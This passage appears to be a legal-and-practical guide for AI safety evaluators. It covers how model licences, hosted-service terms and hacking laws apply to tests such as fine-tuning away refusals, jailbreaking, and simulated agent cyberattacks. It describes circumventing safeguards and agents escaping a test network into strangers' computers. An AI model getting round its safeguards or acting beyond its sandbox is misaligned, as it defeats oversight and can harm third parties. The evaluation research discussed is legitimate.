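Meta added the circumvention ban after the first Llama 3 models. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* doesn't contain it, but the Llama 3.2 policy (Meta's *Use Policy*) does, and the policies for Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 use the same words. The Llama 3 policy also mentions only the US rules on arms exports, not the biological and chemical weapons statutes. An evaluator who repeats an old Llama 3 experiment on Llama 3.3 may therefore be breaking a rule that didn't exist when someone first ran the experiment.

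The policy lists its bans on circumvention and malicious code under the heading "Violate the law or others' rights, including to". An evaluator could argue that the bans are only examples of such violations, so they don't cover a test that breaks no law and violates no one's rights. Meta could answer that "including" makes everything on the list a violation, or that "others' rights" include its own. The second answer is somewhat circular, because the right the user is said to have violated comes from the licence itself.

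### No exception for researchers

Neither the licence nor the policy exempts research, security testing or academic work. In the FAQ, Meta invites researchers, academic institutions and government agencies to email a detailed request if their planned use "is currently prohibited", and promises to consider each request individually.

An evaluator can ask Meta for permission, but that option weakens any claim that Meta never meant the bans to cover researchers, since they wouldn't need permission if they were exempt. Meta gives no deadline for a reply and no criteria for approval, so an evaluator on a six-month grant should write before she commits to a model. Written approval would settle the matter for the work she described. If Meta doesn't reply, she still won't know whether the work is allowed, and Meta will know her plans.

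Meta's model card, a standard summary of a model's design and intended uses, is more favourable to research. According to the card, which the software company Red Hat reproduces in *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct*, the model is for commercial and research use, and one of Meta's main aims in safety training was to give researchers a resource for studying how robust such training is. Researchers can learn little about that robustness without trying to break the safety training. But the card also excludes anything the use policy prohibits from the intended uses. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, a study of 30 developers' policies, Klyman (2024) points out that model cards are not enforceable contracts and that licences generally don't refer to them. The card is therefore better evidence of Meta's hopes for research than of the permission it has given.

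### The policy applied to the three plans

The weapons ban is the main licence term that might forbid **Plan A**, the set of hazardous-biology questions. The argument that it does relies on the words "related to". Questions about making a pathogen more dangerous are plainly related to biological weapons, and a correct answer could help someone plan an attack.

On the other reading, the weapons ban only gives examples of activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm". Counting refusals and marking answers in a laboratory presents very little risk of either. This seems the better reading, and Meta's model card supports it. In the card, Meta recommends that developers build evaluation datasets for their own uses, and reports testing whether the Llama 3 models could help people plan chemical and biological attacks. The evaluator can strengthen her position by using multiple-choice questions,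 which the model answers with a letter instead of a set of instructions, and by keeping any dangerous answers private.

An evaluator's position under the licence is weaker if she also uses jailbreaks. Asking a plain question doesn't circumvent any safety measure, because the model can still refuse, but writing a prompt to defeat that refusal looks much more like intentional circumvention, even though she hasn't changed the weights.

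**Plan B** conflicts directly with the circumvention ban. Refusal training is a safety measure in the ordinary sense of the term, and the evaluator deliberately removes it by fine-tuning the model to stop refusing. If Meta trained the model not to answer certain questions, she also arguably enables functionality that Meta disabled.

She could point out that section 1(a) expressly allows modification, that the model card invites research on the robustness of safety training, and that the ban comes under a heading about violating the law or others' rights. She could also argue that "safety measures" means the separate filters that Meta supplies, such as Llama Guard, since the card puts developers "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case".

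None of these is as strong as the plain wording. A licence can grant a general right to modify the model and still ban one kind of modification, and tailoring safety to a product is different from removing refusals to see how the model behaves without them. An evaluator should treat Plan B on Llama 3.3 as prohibited unless Meta agrees to it in writing.

She might instead download a version from which somebody else has already removed the refusals, but another clause forbids users to "interact with" third-party models designed to generate unlawful content. It is debatable whether a general-purpose model without refusals fits that description. Her experiment would also be less controlled, because she wouldn't know exactly how the other person had changed the model.

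Whether the policy allows **Plan C**, the simulated network attack, depends on what counts as malicious code. On a strict reading, an agent that breaks into 20 machines has to write the kind of code the policy bans, and those machines are computer systems even if the evaluator owns them. The clause makes no exception for an owner who consents.

The more lenient reading starts from the word "malicious". Code that runs only in a sealed test network, against machines set up as targets, harms nobody, and the rest of the clause is about damage to websites and computer systems. Meta's own safety work included a study of whether Llama 3 models could act as autonomous agents in ransomware attacks. Meta doesn't need a licence from itself, so its study is weak evidence of what others may do, but it suggests the company sees such tests as a normal part of safety work. Plan C is probably defensible if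 the network is sealed, but much less so if it is connected to the internet.

The circumvention ban becomes relevant again if the model refuses a task under Plan C and the evaluator keeps rewording the request until it complies. The policy's ban on operating critical infrastructure probably does not cover a simulation of a power station's network, because Meta's example of a forbidden use is an electricity company using Llama to manage a real city's grid.

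### How other licences compare

Plan B would be much easier to justify on OpenAI's gpt-oss. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that both models come under the Apache 2.0 licence and a gpt-oss usage policy. Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict what people use the software for. The smaller model's version of OpenAI's *Usage Policy* adds only a duty to comply with all applicable law, and doesn't mention safeguards. An OpenAI help article presents fine-tuning as one reason to choose an open-weight model.

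In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that accepts text and images. Its licence is also Apache 2.0, according to Meta's *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*. The smallest version fits on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, so a laboratory without a large budget could run it. Unlike Meta's own licence, Apache 2.0 does not exclude EU users of multimodal models. However, Muse Glimmer is generally less capable than Muse Spark, the model Meta distilled it from.

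Klyman's data, which he last updated in April 2024, add an older example from Mistral.

| Model | Licence | Limits on what users may do | Ban on removing safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (Meta) | Meta's own | Long list of forbidden uses | No |
| Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 (Meta) | Meta's own | Long list of forbidden uses, and no multimodal rights for EU licensees | Yes |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence | None in the licence |
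| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Apache 2.0 with a usage policy | Obey the law | No |
| Mixtral-8x7B (Mistral) | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence | None in the licence |

A developer's name is a poor guide to a model's licence. The table lists three different sets of rules for Meta, and Mistral released Mixtral-8x7B without a use policy although it had one for its other services. Databricks, an American data company, attached a use policy to its open model DBRX but not to MPT-30B, which is also open.

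Licences can also restrict things that have little to do with safeguards. In 2024, Alibaba's licence for Qwen-VL restricted companies with more than 100 million users and banned training other models on the model's outputs. Klyman found that DeepSeek's terms at that time prohibited content that subverted state power or damaged the honour of the state. An evaluator testing whether a DeepSeek model would write political propaganda could have broken those terms if the model produced any.

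All of these 2024 documents predate the models an evaluator would want to test now. Before she tests a current model from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba, Mistral, Google or Nvidia, she should open the licence file that came with that exact release and check:

- whether it brings in a separate use policy, as Meta's does
- whether it mentions safeguards, guardrails, safety measures or disabled functions
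- whether a breach ends the licence automatically or only if the developer decides to end it
- whether it excludes users by country, company size or commercial purpose
- what she must do if she shares modified weights or a model trained on the outputs

Klyman counted 127 different forbidden uses across the 30 policies he studied. Every developer banned content that breaks the law, but only seven explicitly banned weapons-related content. The 12 developers that released weights forbade an average of 24.5 uses, while the 18 that kept their main models closed forbade an average of 20.

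Klyman suggests several reasons why the developers with less control over their models had longer lists of restrictions. Many open developers use ready-made licences with a standard set of restrictions. The sample also leaves out open developers with no policy, which raises the average. And a developer that can't enforce its rules against individual users loses little by adding more of them. If the last reason is right, a developer may not have carefully considered how each ban would affect safety research.

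### What could follow from a breach

Suppose an evaluator carries out Plan B on Llama 3.3 without permission and Meta objects. Meta's simplest response would be to terminate her licence and require her to delete the model. This would be a nuisance for a researcher who has finished her experiments, but it would do much more damage to a laboratory that had built years of work or a product on Llama.

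Meta could also sue for copyright infringement if the evaluator went beyond what the licence permits, or kept the model after losing that permission. A copyright licence allows copying that would otherwise infringe the owner's rights. But the claim depends on copyright protecting the weights, and Klyman notes that this is unclear. Copyright law was designed to protect human authorship, so it may not cover weights produced by automated training.

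A claim for breach of contract doesn't depend on copyright. Meta would have to show that the evaluator agreed to the terms and, ordinarily, that the breach caused a loss. Agreement is easy to show if she clicked to accept the terms and harder if she got the weights from a third party. A paper reporting that an afternoon of fine-tuning removed the model's refusals might embarrass Meta without causing a measurable financial loss.

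A licence becomes harder for the developer to enforce as copies of the model spread. Klyman describes an argument that the use restrictions in Responsible AI Licenses, a family of standard licences, are ineffective because people who receive a model needn't enforce them against those they pass it to, and the developer can't sue those later recipients. Meta tries to avoid the problem by requiring everyone who distributes Llama to include the licence, and by treating use of the model as acceptance. A court would still have to decide whether running a file is enough to form a contract.

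Meta would probably learn of the breach from the evaluator herself. Once someone has downloaded a Llama model, Meta can't see its inputs or outputs unless the user publishes them or sends them to the company. Meta does collect contact details from people who download the weights through its own page, and it provides an email address for reporting violations. But someone who misuses the model quietly leaves little to report, while a published tampering study names the researcher and the model and describes the method in full.

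Outsiders cannot easily find out how often developers have enforced such clauses against researchers. Klyman found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies, and a private warning letter or request to withdraw some weights would leave no public record. Evaluators should therefore be wary of assurances that developers never enforce these clauses against researchers. They should also avoid overestimating the risk, since a developer that sued would be bringing an uncertain claim, for little money, against someone who had found a flaw in its product.

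The risk also depends on who the evaluator is. A hobbyist may decide to accept it. At a university or charity, lawyers, insurers or funders can each stop a project because the licence appears to prohibit it, even if the developer has said nothing.

### Whether developers should restrict use at all

One argument for use restrictions is that many people will follow them. Klyman expects companies to comply with the policies on open-weight models because breaking them carries legal risk, even if the developer would have trouble winning in court. Most individual users don't want to generate prohibited content, and a clear policy can encourage responsible use without enforcement. If a company considers building a harassment tool on Llama, its lawyers can cite the policy as a reason not to. A developer that can't recall the weights or watch how people use them can therefore keep some influence with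 little effort.

The argument against these policies is that they have the least effect on the people who worry developers most. A terrorist won't abandon a plan because it breaches a licence. Klyman also criticises the policies for shifting responsibility from the company that built the model to its users, who may be badly placed to bear it. His example is someone at risk of self-harm who asks a model for help, and treating that person as a rule-breaker protects nobody.

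Both arguments can be right, because they concern different users. The circumvention ban, however, is a poor rule under either one. It deters companies such as security firms and research laboratories that would have tested the safeguards and published their findings, while attackers who want an unrestricted model can remove the refusals anyway or download a copy from someone who has. Klyman notes that some developers of research models adopt no use policy because restrictions could discourage safety researchers from attacking their models.

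Meta could add a sentence to the policy that exempts good-faith testing and keeps the ban on sharing modified weights. An evaluator could then remove the refusals on her own computer, record what the model can do and delete the result. Meta might reply that without the full ban it would have no contractual ground for objecting to someone who distributes tampered copies of Llama to the public. That is a fair reason to restrict distribution, but a much weaker reason to forbid private testing. Some bad actors would claim the exemption dishonestly, but it would give them little, because they could already do the same work unseen.

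## Reading the terms of a hosted model

A licence such as Meta's governs work that the developer can't see. With a hosted model, the company receives every question the evaluator asks and can close her account during a test. She also has more documents to read, and the company can replace them while her project is running.

### Which documents apply

A hosted service normally has terms of service, which form the contract, and a usage policy, which lists forbidden uses. The terms often differ between the app and the API. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover ChatGPT and its other services for individuals, while API customers agree to separate business terms. Residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have their own version of the consumer terms. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add rules for particular products and take priority if they conflict with the customer's main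 agreement. An evaluator who reads only the agreement she accepted at sign-up could miss the rule that determines whether her evaluation is allowed.

Loyal Agents, a project on the duties that AI products owe their users, gathered four companies' documents in April 2026. The table lists the main documents, with OpenAI's usage policies updated to the latest version.

| Company | Terms for the consumer app | Rules on use |
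|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Terms of Use, 1 January 2026 | Usage policies, 20 November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Consumer Terms of Service, 8 October 2025 | Usage Policy |
| Google | Terms of Service, 22 May 2024 | Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy |
| xAI | Consumer Terms of Service, 10 April 2026 | Acceptable Use Policy |

Anthropic's Usage Policy covers its consumer and API services. xAI has separate terms for enterprise customers. When Loyal Agents tried to collect providers' terms automatically, the OpenAI and xAI websites blocked its requests as suspected bot traffic, so the project took its copies from an internet archive.

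OpenAI updated its service terms on 13 November 2026 and its usage policies a week later. An evaluator who started in October would have finished under different documents from the ones she first read. She should save dated copies of both, as with a licence, and check for changes before each round of tests.

### What OpenAI forbids

Under the consumer terms, users may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" on OpenAI's services, or get around its rate limits. The June 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement for API and business customers has a matching ban, and so do its *Education terms*. An evaluator therefore gets no extra freedom to try jailbreaks by switching from ChatGPT to the API or using a university's account.

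The choice between app and API matters for automated testing. The consumer terms ban automatically extracting the model's output, which would cover a script that types 100 biology questions into ChatGPT and saves the replies. OpenAI's *Business terms* let customers extract data through the API, so an evaluator can send the same 100 questions that way without breaking this rule.

Users also may not reverse engineer the services or try to discover their underlying components, including the models, except where the law overrides the ban. Counting refusals is very unlikely to qualify as reverse engineering. An evaluator who used thousands of replies to work out how a hidden filter operates would find it harder to argue that the ban doesn't apply.

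Another clause forbids using the model's output to develop competing models. This could affect an evaluator who trains a small classifier on the replies to count refusals. The OpenAI business terms make an exception for classifiers that the customer doesn't distribute or offer commercially, so she could use hers in her laboratory but couldn't release it with her paper. Meta's licence for Llama 3.3 would let her publish a classifier trained on that model's replies if its name began with "Llama".

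API customers may not buy, sell or transfer API keys, so a laboratory that loses its account can't borrow one from a university.

The most important rule for risk evaluation was the ban on "unsolicited safety testing" in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect on 29 October 2025 and applied to all the company's products. The policies listed "circumventing our safeguards" as a separate forbidden use, so on a plain reading, an uninvited tester could break the first rule without attempting a jailbreak.

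"Unsolicited safety testing" might instead mean using ChatGPT to probe other people's systems without their consent. The same list forbids breaking into "another's system or property", and this item doesn't specify whose safety is being tested, whereas the next refers to "our safeguards". But people usually say *security* testing when they mean probing computer systems, and "safety testing" is the ordinary term for what AI evaluators do. A university lawyer would probably not want to rely on the narrower reading.

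OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) replaced that version on 20 November 2026. Anyone planning to test an OpenAI model should first check the new text for both phrases. If it still bans unsolicited testing, they need an invitation even for a test that doesn't try to bypass the safeguards.

The word "unsolicited" leaves room for tests that OpenAI has agreed to, but an outsider can't learn from it how to get that agreement. She should also read two documents listed on OpenAI's *Terms & policies* page: a sharing and publication policy that covers research access, and a vulnerability disclosure policy that defines good faith.

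OpenAI is more permissive about publication. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), outside evaluators may publish without the company's approval if they independently tested the public version of a released model. Evaluators who work under a confidentiality agreement before release need approval first. This describes OpenAI's dealings with assessors it already knows, so other evaluators can't rely on it as permission to run the tests.

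### Five providers compared

In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), Davidson, Burnat and colleagues compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which they collected in November 2025. They listed every clause of Anthropic's terms, which were the most comprehensive, then checked the other four companies' terms against the list and added any clauses that Anthropic lacked. They sorted the clauses into 15 categories and published the full table online.

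Anthropic had terms in all 15 categories, OpenAI in 13, Google in 10, DeepSeek in 8 and xAI in 7. These totals partly reflect the method, because the categories came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms. The table below lists the categories that matter most to a risk evaluator. Most of the others concern harmful content and the treatment of people, such as child safety, fraud and misinformation.

| Subject of the terms | Anthropic | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Google | xAI |
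|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Platform abuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compromising computers or networks | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Developing weapons | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Compromising critical infrastructure | Yes | – | – | – | – |

A dash in the table doesn't mean that a company permits the conduct, because a company with no specific clause on weapons may still forbid weapons-related conduct as illegal. The table is also fairly rough. Davidson and colleagues write that all five companies had some language on fraud or scams, but their table leaves DeepSeek's fraud entry blank.

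"Platform abuse" is the category that affects evaluators most. All five companies mention it, and Davidson and colleagues report that the terms often covered breaching guardrails and getting around bans. They conclude that research on how easily users can poison models or breach guardrails "would be prohibited", whether or not the research counts as red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

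They state this conclusion in their discussion without going through it clause by clause. It is convincing for OpenAI, whose wording is explicit, but for the other four companies "often" leaves some doubt about which one forbids what. An evaluator who wants to jailbreak Gemini, for instance, would have to check Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, its Gemini API terms and its wider API terms, and Davidson and colleagues found it hard to tell which of Google's documents applied.

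Some clauses cause trouble for reasons unrelated to safeguards. OpenAI must review and approve any use of its services for "national security or intelligence purposes". A study of whether a model could help with a biological attack might well count as such a use, especially if a defence ministry paid for it. Davidson and colleagues found no direct link for requesting that review. A funder could therefore approve a project without realising the project needs OpenAI's consent, and the researcher might not know whom to ask.

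Their proposed remedy is a standard "Research Use" addendum to companies' terms, which would expressly permit genuine research with ethical oversight. It would help most where the wording of the terms is unclear. It wouldn't stop an automated filter from rejecting a researcher's question, because the filter screens questions without taking the contract into account.

### What can stop a test partway

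An evaluator whose work breaks no terms may still lose her account. OpenAI warned in 2025 that users who broke or circumvented its rules and safeguards might lose access or face other penalties. Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News. An evaluator's questions about hazardous biology could look much like this kind of use to the staff who review such accounts. If she lost her account, she couldn't ask her remaining questions or check her earlier results.

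Some companies check who a customer is before giving access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for their most cyber-capable models. A security firm or university can probably do this, but a hobbyist with no organisation may not be able to, however skilled.

Access can also depend on citizenship. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that in June 2026 the U.S. government barred non-citizens from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company suspended Fable 5. Even a short suspension could spoil a comparison that depends on running several models in the same month, and a citizenship rule would allow only some members of many university research groups to use the models.

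Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) met different obstacles when they studied health advice from consumer chatbots in *Testing the Black Box*. They wanted to know whether the advice differs from person to person, and whether the chatbots tell users what they want to hear. They created simulated users who varied in location, browsing context, beliefs and social circumstances, and turned established questionnaires, such as one on attitudes to vaccination, into multi-turn conversations.

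The team couldn't tell which facts about a user affected a chatbot's answers. The chatbot might use the person's location, cookies, subscription or earlier conversations, and the researchers couldn't always reset it to a clean state. If two simulated patients got different advice, the cause might have been their profiles, random variation or a safety filter. Terms of service, rate limits and bot detection also restricted large-scale testing.

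Testing through the API avoids some of these problems, but the API is a different product from the app. An API request may not pass through the app's memory, personalisation or extra safety filters. Gorijavolu and colleagues point out that a study that uses only the API could miss the behaviour it was designed to find. A jailbreak that works through the API may fail in the app, or the other way round, so evaluators should report which one they tested.

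Hosted models also change, and Gorijavolu and colleagues found that consumer chatbots did so without version numbers that outsiders could trace. Suppose an evaluator finds that a chatbot refuses 80 of 100 questions in March and 60 in June. She can't tell whether the company replaced the model, edited its standing instructions or relaxed a filter. Someone who downloaded an open-weight model in March could run the same file in June.

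The paper is good evidence that a serious research team can meet all these obstacles in one project. It can't show how common they are, because it gives no count of blocked accounts or failed runs.

### SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2

SaferAI, a non-profit, evaluated GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's public API, and so tested an open-weight model as a hosted one. It compared GLM-5.2 with closed models on cyber and biology tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and refused none of the offensive-cyber tasks or dual-use biology tasks (those useful for both legitimate and harmful work).

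Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many tasks that SaferAI couldn't complete the CyberGym benchmark with it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) explains that CyberGym measures how well a model can find known security vulnerabilities. SaferAI could therefore score only the open model on the whole benchmark.

Refusals can make it hard to tell which of two models is more capable. Suppose one model refuses 60 of 100 tasks and solves 30 of the 40 it attempts. If the evaluator counts refusals as failures, it scores 30%. If the evaluator excludes them, it scores 75%, but the 40 tasks it attempted may have been easier or more innocent-looking than the rest. If it had attempted all 100, it could have solved anywhere from 30 to 90, so a second model that refuses nothing and solves 60 could be either more or less capable.

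The 30% is a reasonable measure of what an ordinary customer can get from the hosted product, but not of what the model could do if someone got past its safeguards. In this example, that figure could be anywhere from 30% to 90%.

SaferAI's main findings agree with those of AISI and CAISI. SaferAI saw no refusals, but that result is specific to its tasks and to Z.ai's service at the time. A different host could add a filter, and bluntly malicious requests might get a different response than the technical tasks in a benchmark did.

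Terms that ban attacks on safeguards make the best-defended models the hardest to study. When Claude refuses an evaluator's request, she has to either stop or work around the refusal, and working around it may well breach the terms. She does not face this problem with a model that never refuses her requests. Public evidence about what models can do will therefore tend to build up fastest for the models that refuse least.

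Another example is *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study done for Anthropic. It reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed on Claude models with safeguards in place. Z.ai competes with Anthropic, so readers have good reason to want both results checked. An outsider can check the first by downloading GLM-5.3, but to check the second she would have to attack Claude's safeguards on Anthropic's servers. Davidson and colleagues think the terms of five companies, including Anthropic, would prohibit this.

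### Open-weight models on someone else's servers

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. Like Apache 2.0, this licence doesn't restrict use. A laboratory that runs the weights on its own machines has to do little under the licence beyond keeping the copyright notice. If it sends its test questions to Z.ai's API, it becomes Z.ai's customer and also has to follow that service's terms.

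DeepSeek publishes its weights but also runs a hosted service. Davidson and colleagues found that the service's terms ban platform abuse and compromising computer systems. Disputes with DeepSeek go to Hangzhou, China, and those with xAI go to Texas. A European researcher who has DeepSeek's weights on her own server doesn't need to agree to the service terms.

When an outside host runs the model, the host's contract applies on top of the developer's licence. The host can ban jailbreaking even if the licence allows it, but it can't waive the developer's restrictions, so in practice the evaluator has to follow the stricter rule on each point.

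Hosting also changes what an evaluator is measuring. If a hosted open-weight model refuses a question, the refusal may come from the model's training or from a filter the host has added. She can find out which by running a sample of the same questions on a downloaded copy, if she can get the hardware. If she can't, she should name the host in her results and not present the refusal rate as a property of the weights.

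As a middle course, an evaluator can rent an empty server and install the model herself. The cloud company will still have rules on use, but she avoids the added filters and limits of a model service. For a model as large as GLM-5.2, this costs much more than paying by the token, so many small groups will prefer a host whose terms they can accept.

### Why companies have these rules

Companies want to detect and stop misuse. Anthropic could find the accounts involved in possible biological weapons work because it runs Claude on its own servers, and CBS News reports that the company used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. A ban on circumvention gives a company clear grounds for closing such an account without proving what the user intended.

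Limits on access can also give defenders a head start. Anthropic first released Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing. These defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had similar models, according to Fasano and colleagues. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 had a similar purpose, but Axios reported in August 2026 that the company planned to hold back the weights for only two weeks. Anyone can use the model once the weights are out, so Z.ai's partners had far less time than Anthropic's.

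Other clauses mainly protect the business. The ban on competing models bars rivals from training cheaply on a company's output, and rate limits keep a few heavy users from slowing the service for everyone else. Both can hinder evaluators, though neither has much to do with dangerous capabilities.

A company that hosts a model can filter an attacker's requests and close the attacker's account, so the usual complaint about use restrictions in open licences, that attackers ignore them, applies less to hosted models. The attacker may open another account, but that takes effort and perhaps a false identity. If a company relaxed its enforcement for anyone who claimed to be a researcher, attackers would soon make the same claim, and its staff often couldn't tell who was lying.

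This is a good reason to monitor testers and perhaps to ask them to register, but a much weaker reason to ban all testing the company didn't request. The company could keep every filter in place and still promise not to punish people who get past the filters and report how they did it, which is roughly the safe harbour that Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. A general ban also lets the company choose who examines its model.

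Blocking honest users also harms security, as Hugging Face's investigators found when closed models refused to help them analyse a real attack. In a July 2026 letter quoted by CBS News, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued more broadly that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Anthropic didn't sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop.

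### The terms applied to plans A and C

**Plan A**, the set of hazardous-biology questions, can technically be run on a hosted model but is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2025 policy. With Llama 3.3, the evaluator would have a fairly low risk of breaching the terms if she asked plain questions and accepted every refusal. This approach would also comply with OpenAI's ban on circumventing safeguards, but not with its ban on unsolicited safety testing. Unless the November 2026 policy has dropped that ban, she should get OpenAI's written agreement first.

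An evaluator testing Claude, Gemini or Grok should check the usage policy for an equivalent ban. If there isn't one, plain questions sent through the API from the evaluator's own account are probably defensible, although Anthropic's terms on weapons are open to the same argument about purpose as Meta's. Multiple-choice questions help with these models too.

She should save each reply as it arrives, along with the date, the model's exact name and whether she used the app or the API. She should also separate refusals written by the model from error messages and blocked requests. If her account closes after 60 questions, she will still have a usable record of those 60.

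OpenAI's wording is slightly more favorable to **Plan C**, the simulated network attack, than Meta's. OpenAI's 2025 policy forbids the compromise of "another's system or property", and a sealed test network belongs to the evaluator. Meta's ban on malicious code isn't limited to other people's systems. But Plan C is a safety test, so OpenAI's rule on unsolicited testing applies to it, as it does to Plan A.

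The practical obstacles are larger for Plan C. Ten long runs could exceed an ordinary account's usage limits, and opening extra accounts to get around them would break the terms. The strongest cyber models may require registration. A refusal at step 5 of 32 can also end a run that would have gone much further, so a single refusal can lose more data than it would in a list of separate questions.

When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused requests, AISI repeated them. A government institute may have an agreement that allows this on a hosted model, but an outside evaluator who resubmits a task until the model complies is arguably bypassing a safety mitigation. The evaluator can avoid this problem by deciding in advance to make one attempt per run, leave the wording unchanged, and record the step at which the model refuses. The score will then reflect the product as customers receive it. To find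 out how much of the task the model could have completed, the evaluator would need a version with fewer safeguards.

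## Checking the law that applies whatever the licence says

A risk evaluation can break the law even if the developer has agreed to it. Meta could approve Plan B in writing, but neither its approval nor a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 would give an evaluator the right to enter someone else's network or make illegal images.

An evaluator who runs the weights on her own machine avoids most of the risk under laws about access to other people's computers. This does very little to reduce the risk under laws on what people may make, keep or pass on, which also apply to a private laptop. Laws also differ by country, and an evaluator in London who uses a server in California may have to follow the law of both places.

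### Unauthorised access in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by going beyond the access one has. An evaluator of a hosted model uses the hosting company's computers, so the company might argue that breaking its terms made her access unauthorised.

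The Supreme Court weakened that argument in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. He had permission to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court held that he had not violated the CFAA, because people exceed their authorised access only when they get information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or folders.

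OpenAI's 2025 ban on unsolicited safety testing largely restricted why people could use the service. An evaluator who sends 100 biology questions through her own API key uses the same part of the service as every other customer. After *Van Buren*, those questions are unlikely to count as a federal crime, even if they breach the contract.

The Court did not decide whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can put part of a computer off limits, or whether a contract can too. This leaves some doubt about jailbreaks, because a prosecutor could describe a refusal as a barrier and the jailbreak as a way through it. An evaluator who uses a jailbreak probably hasn't entered an off-limits part of the computer, because the model writes a new answer to each prompt. Her position would be much worse if her prompt made the service disclose another customer's conversations.

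An evaluator whose account OpenAI has closed also risks violating the CFAA if she continues through a new account or a colleague's. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled on a dispute between Facebook and a company called Power Ventures. It held that breaching a website's terms was not enough by itself to violate the CFAA, but that Power Ventures had violated it by continuing to access the site after Facebook told it in writing to stop.

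### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. Its announcement, *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability, in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the findings mainly to make that type of device or online service, or the people who use it, safer. Looking for flaws in order to extort money doesn't qualify, even if the person doing it calls it research.

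Under the same policy, breaking an access restriction in a website's terms of service is not enough to justify federal charges, nor is, for example, using a pseudonym on a social network that bans them. The law firm Morrison Foerster links these examples to *Van Buren* in *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research*. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before bringing any CFAA charge.

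The policy covers only part of an AI evaluator's work, so it isn't general protection for AI safety research. A jailbreak that defeats a company's filters is arguably a security flaw, but a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens isn't, because the software hasn't malfunctioned. An evaluator who only asks questions through a paid account may not need the policy, since her access is probably authorised anyway.

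The DOJ policy also binds only federal prosecutors. US states have their own computer crime laws, and a company can sue under the CFAA itself. *DOJ revises CFAA charging policy to provide clarity for cybersecurity research*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, stresses that the revision does not affect civil liability and questions how much it changed the department's approach. A company that sues will usually need to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Asking a model a hundred biology questions is very unlikely to cause such losses, but an automated attack that disrupts the service could. Only the company can remove the risk of a civil suit, by promising not to sue.

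The Justice Department can also withdraw a policy far more easily than Congress can repeal a law. The announcement is now in the department's archive, with a notice that it may be outdated. Before anyone relies on the policy, a lawyer should check the current Justice Manual, the department's handbook for prosecutors.

The CFAA hardly matters for an evaluator who runs Plan A or Plan B on her own computer, because she isn't accessing anyone else's. The same is largely true if she rents a server and stays within the part she rents.

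Owning the hardware gives much less protection in Plan C, the simulated network attack. If the agent gets out of the test network and into a stranger's computer, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, it makes no difference where the model was running. The main CFAA offences require intent, so an evaluator who sealed the network carefully could argue that she never intended the break-in. Her case would be weaker if she had given the agent internet access and knew that it tended to attack whatever it found. The law is unsettled on how courts should judge a person's intent when an agent chooses its own targets.

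### The UK's Computer Misuse Act

In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer intending to gain access to a program or data, knowing the access is unauthorised. The offender doesn't have to succeed or cause damage. The Act has no general defence for good-faith research, and *Van Buren* doesn't bind British courts.

Sending ordinary questions to a hosted model still looks fairly safe, because the company invites its customers to send text. But if the company's terms expressly ban safety testing, a prosecutor could argue that it never authorised access for that purpose. As in the US, downloading the weights removes this problem for Plans A and B.

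The Act also makes it a crime to supply a program or data in the belief that someone is likely to use it for computer misuse. If the model writes working attacks on real software during Plan C and the evaluator later publishes them, she may be at risk even though she ran everything on her own machine. She can reduce the risk by reporting vulnerabilities privately and leaving the working code out of her paper.

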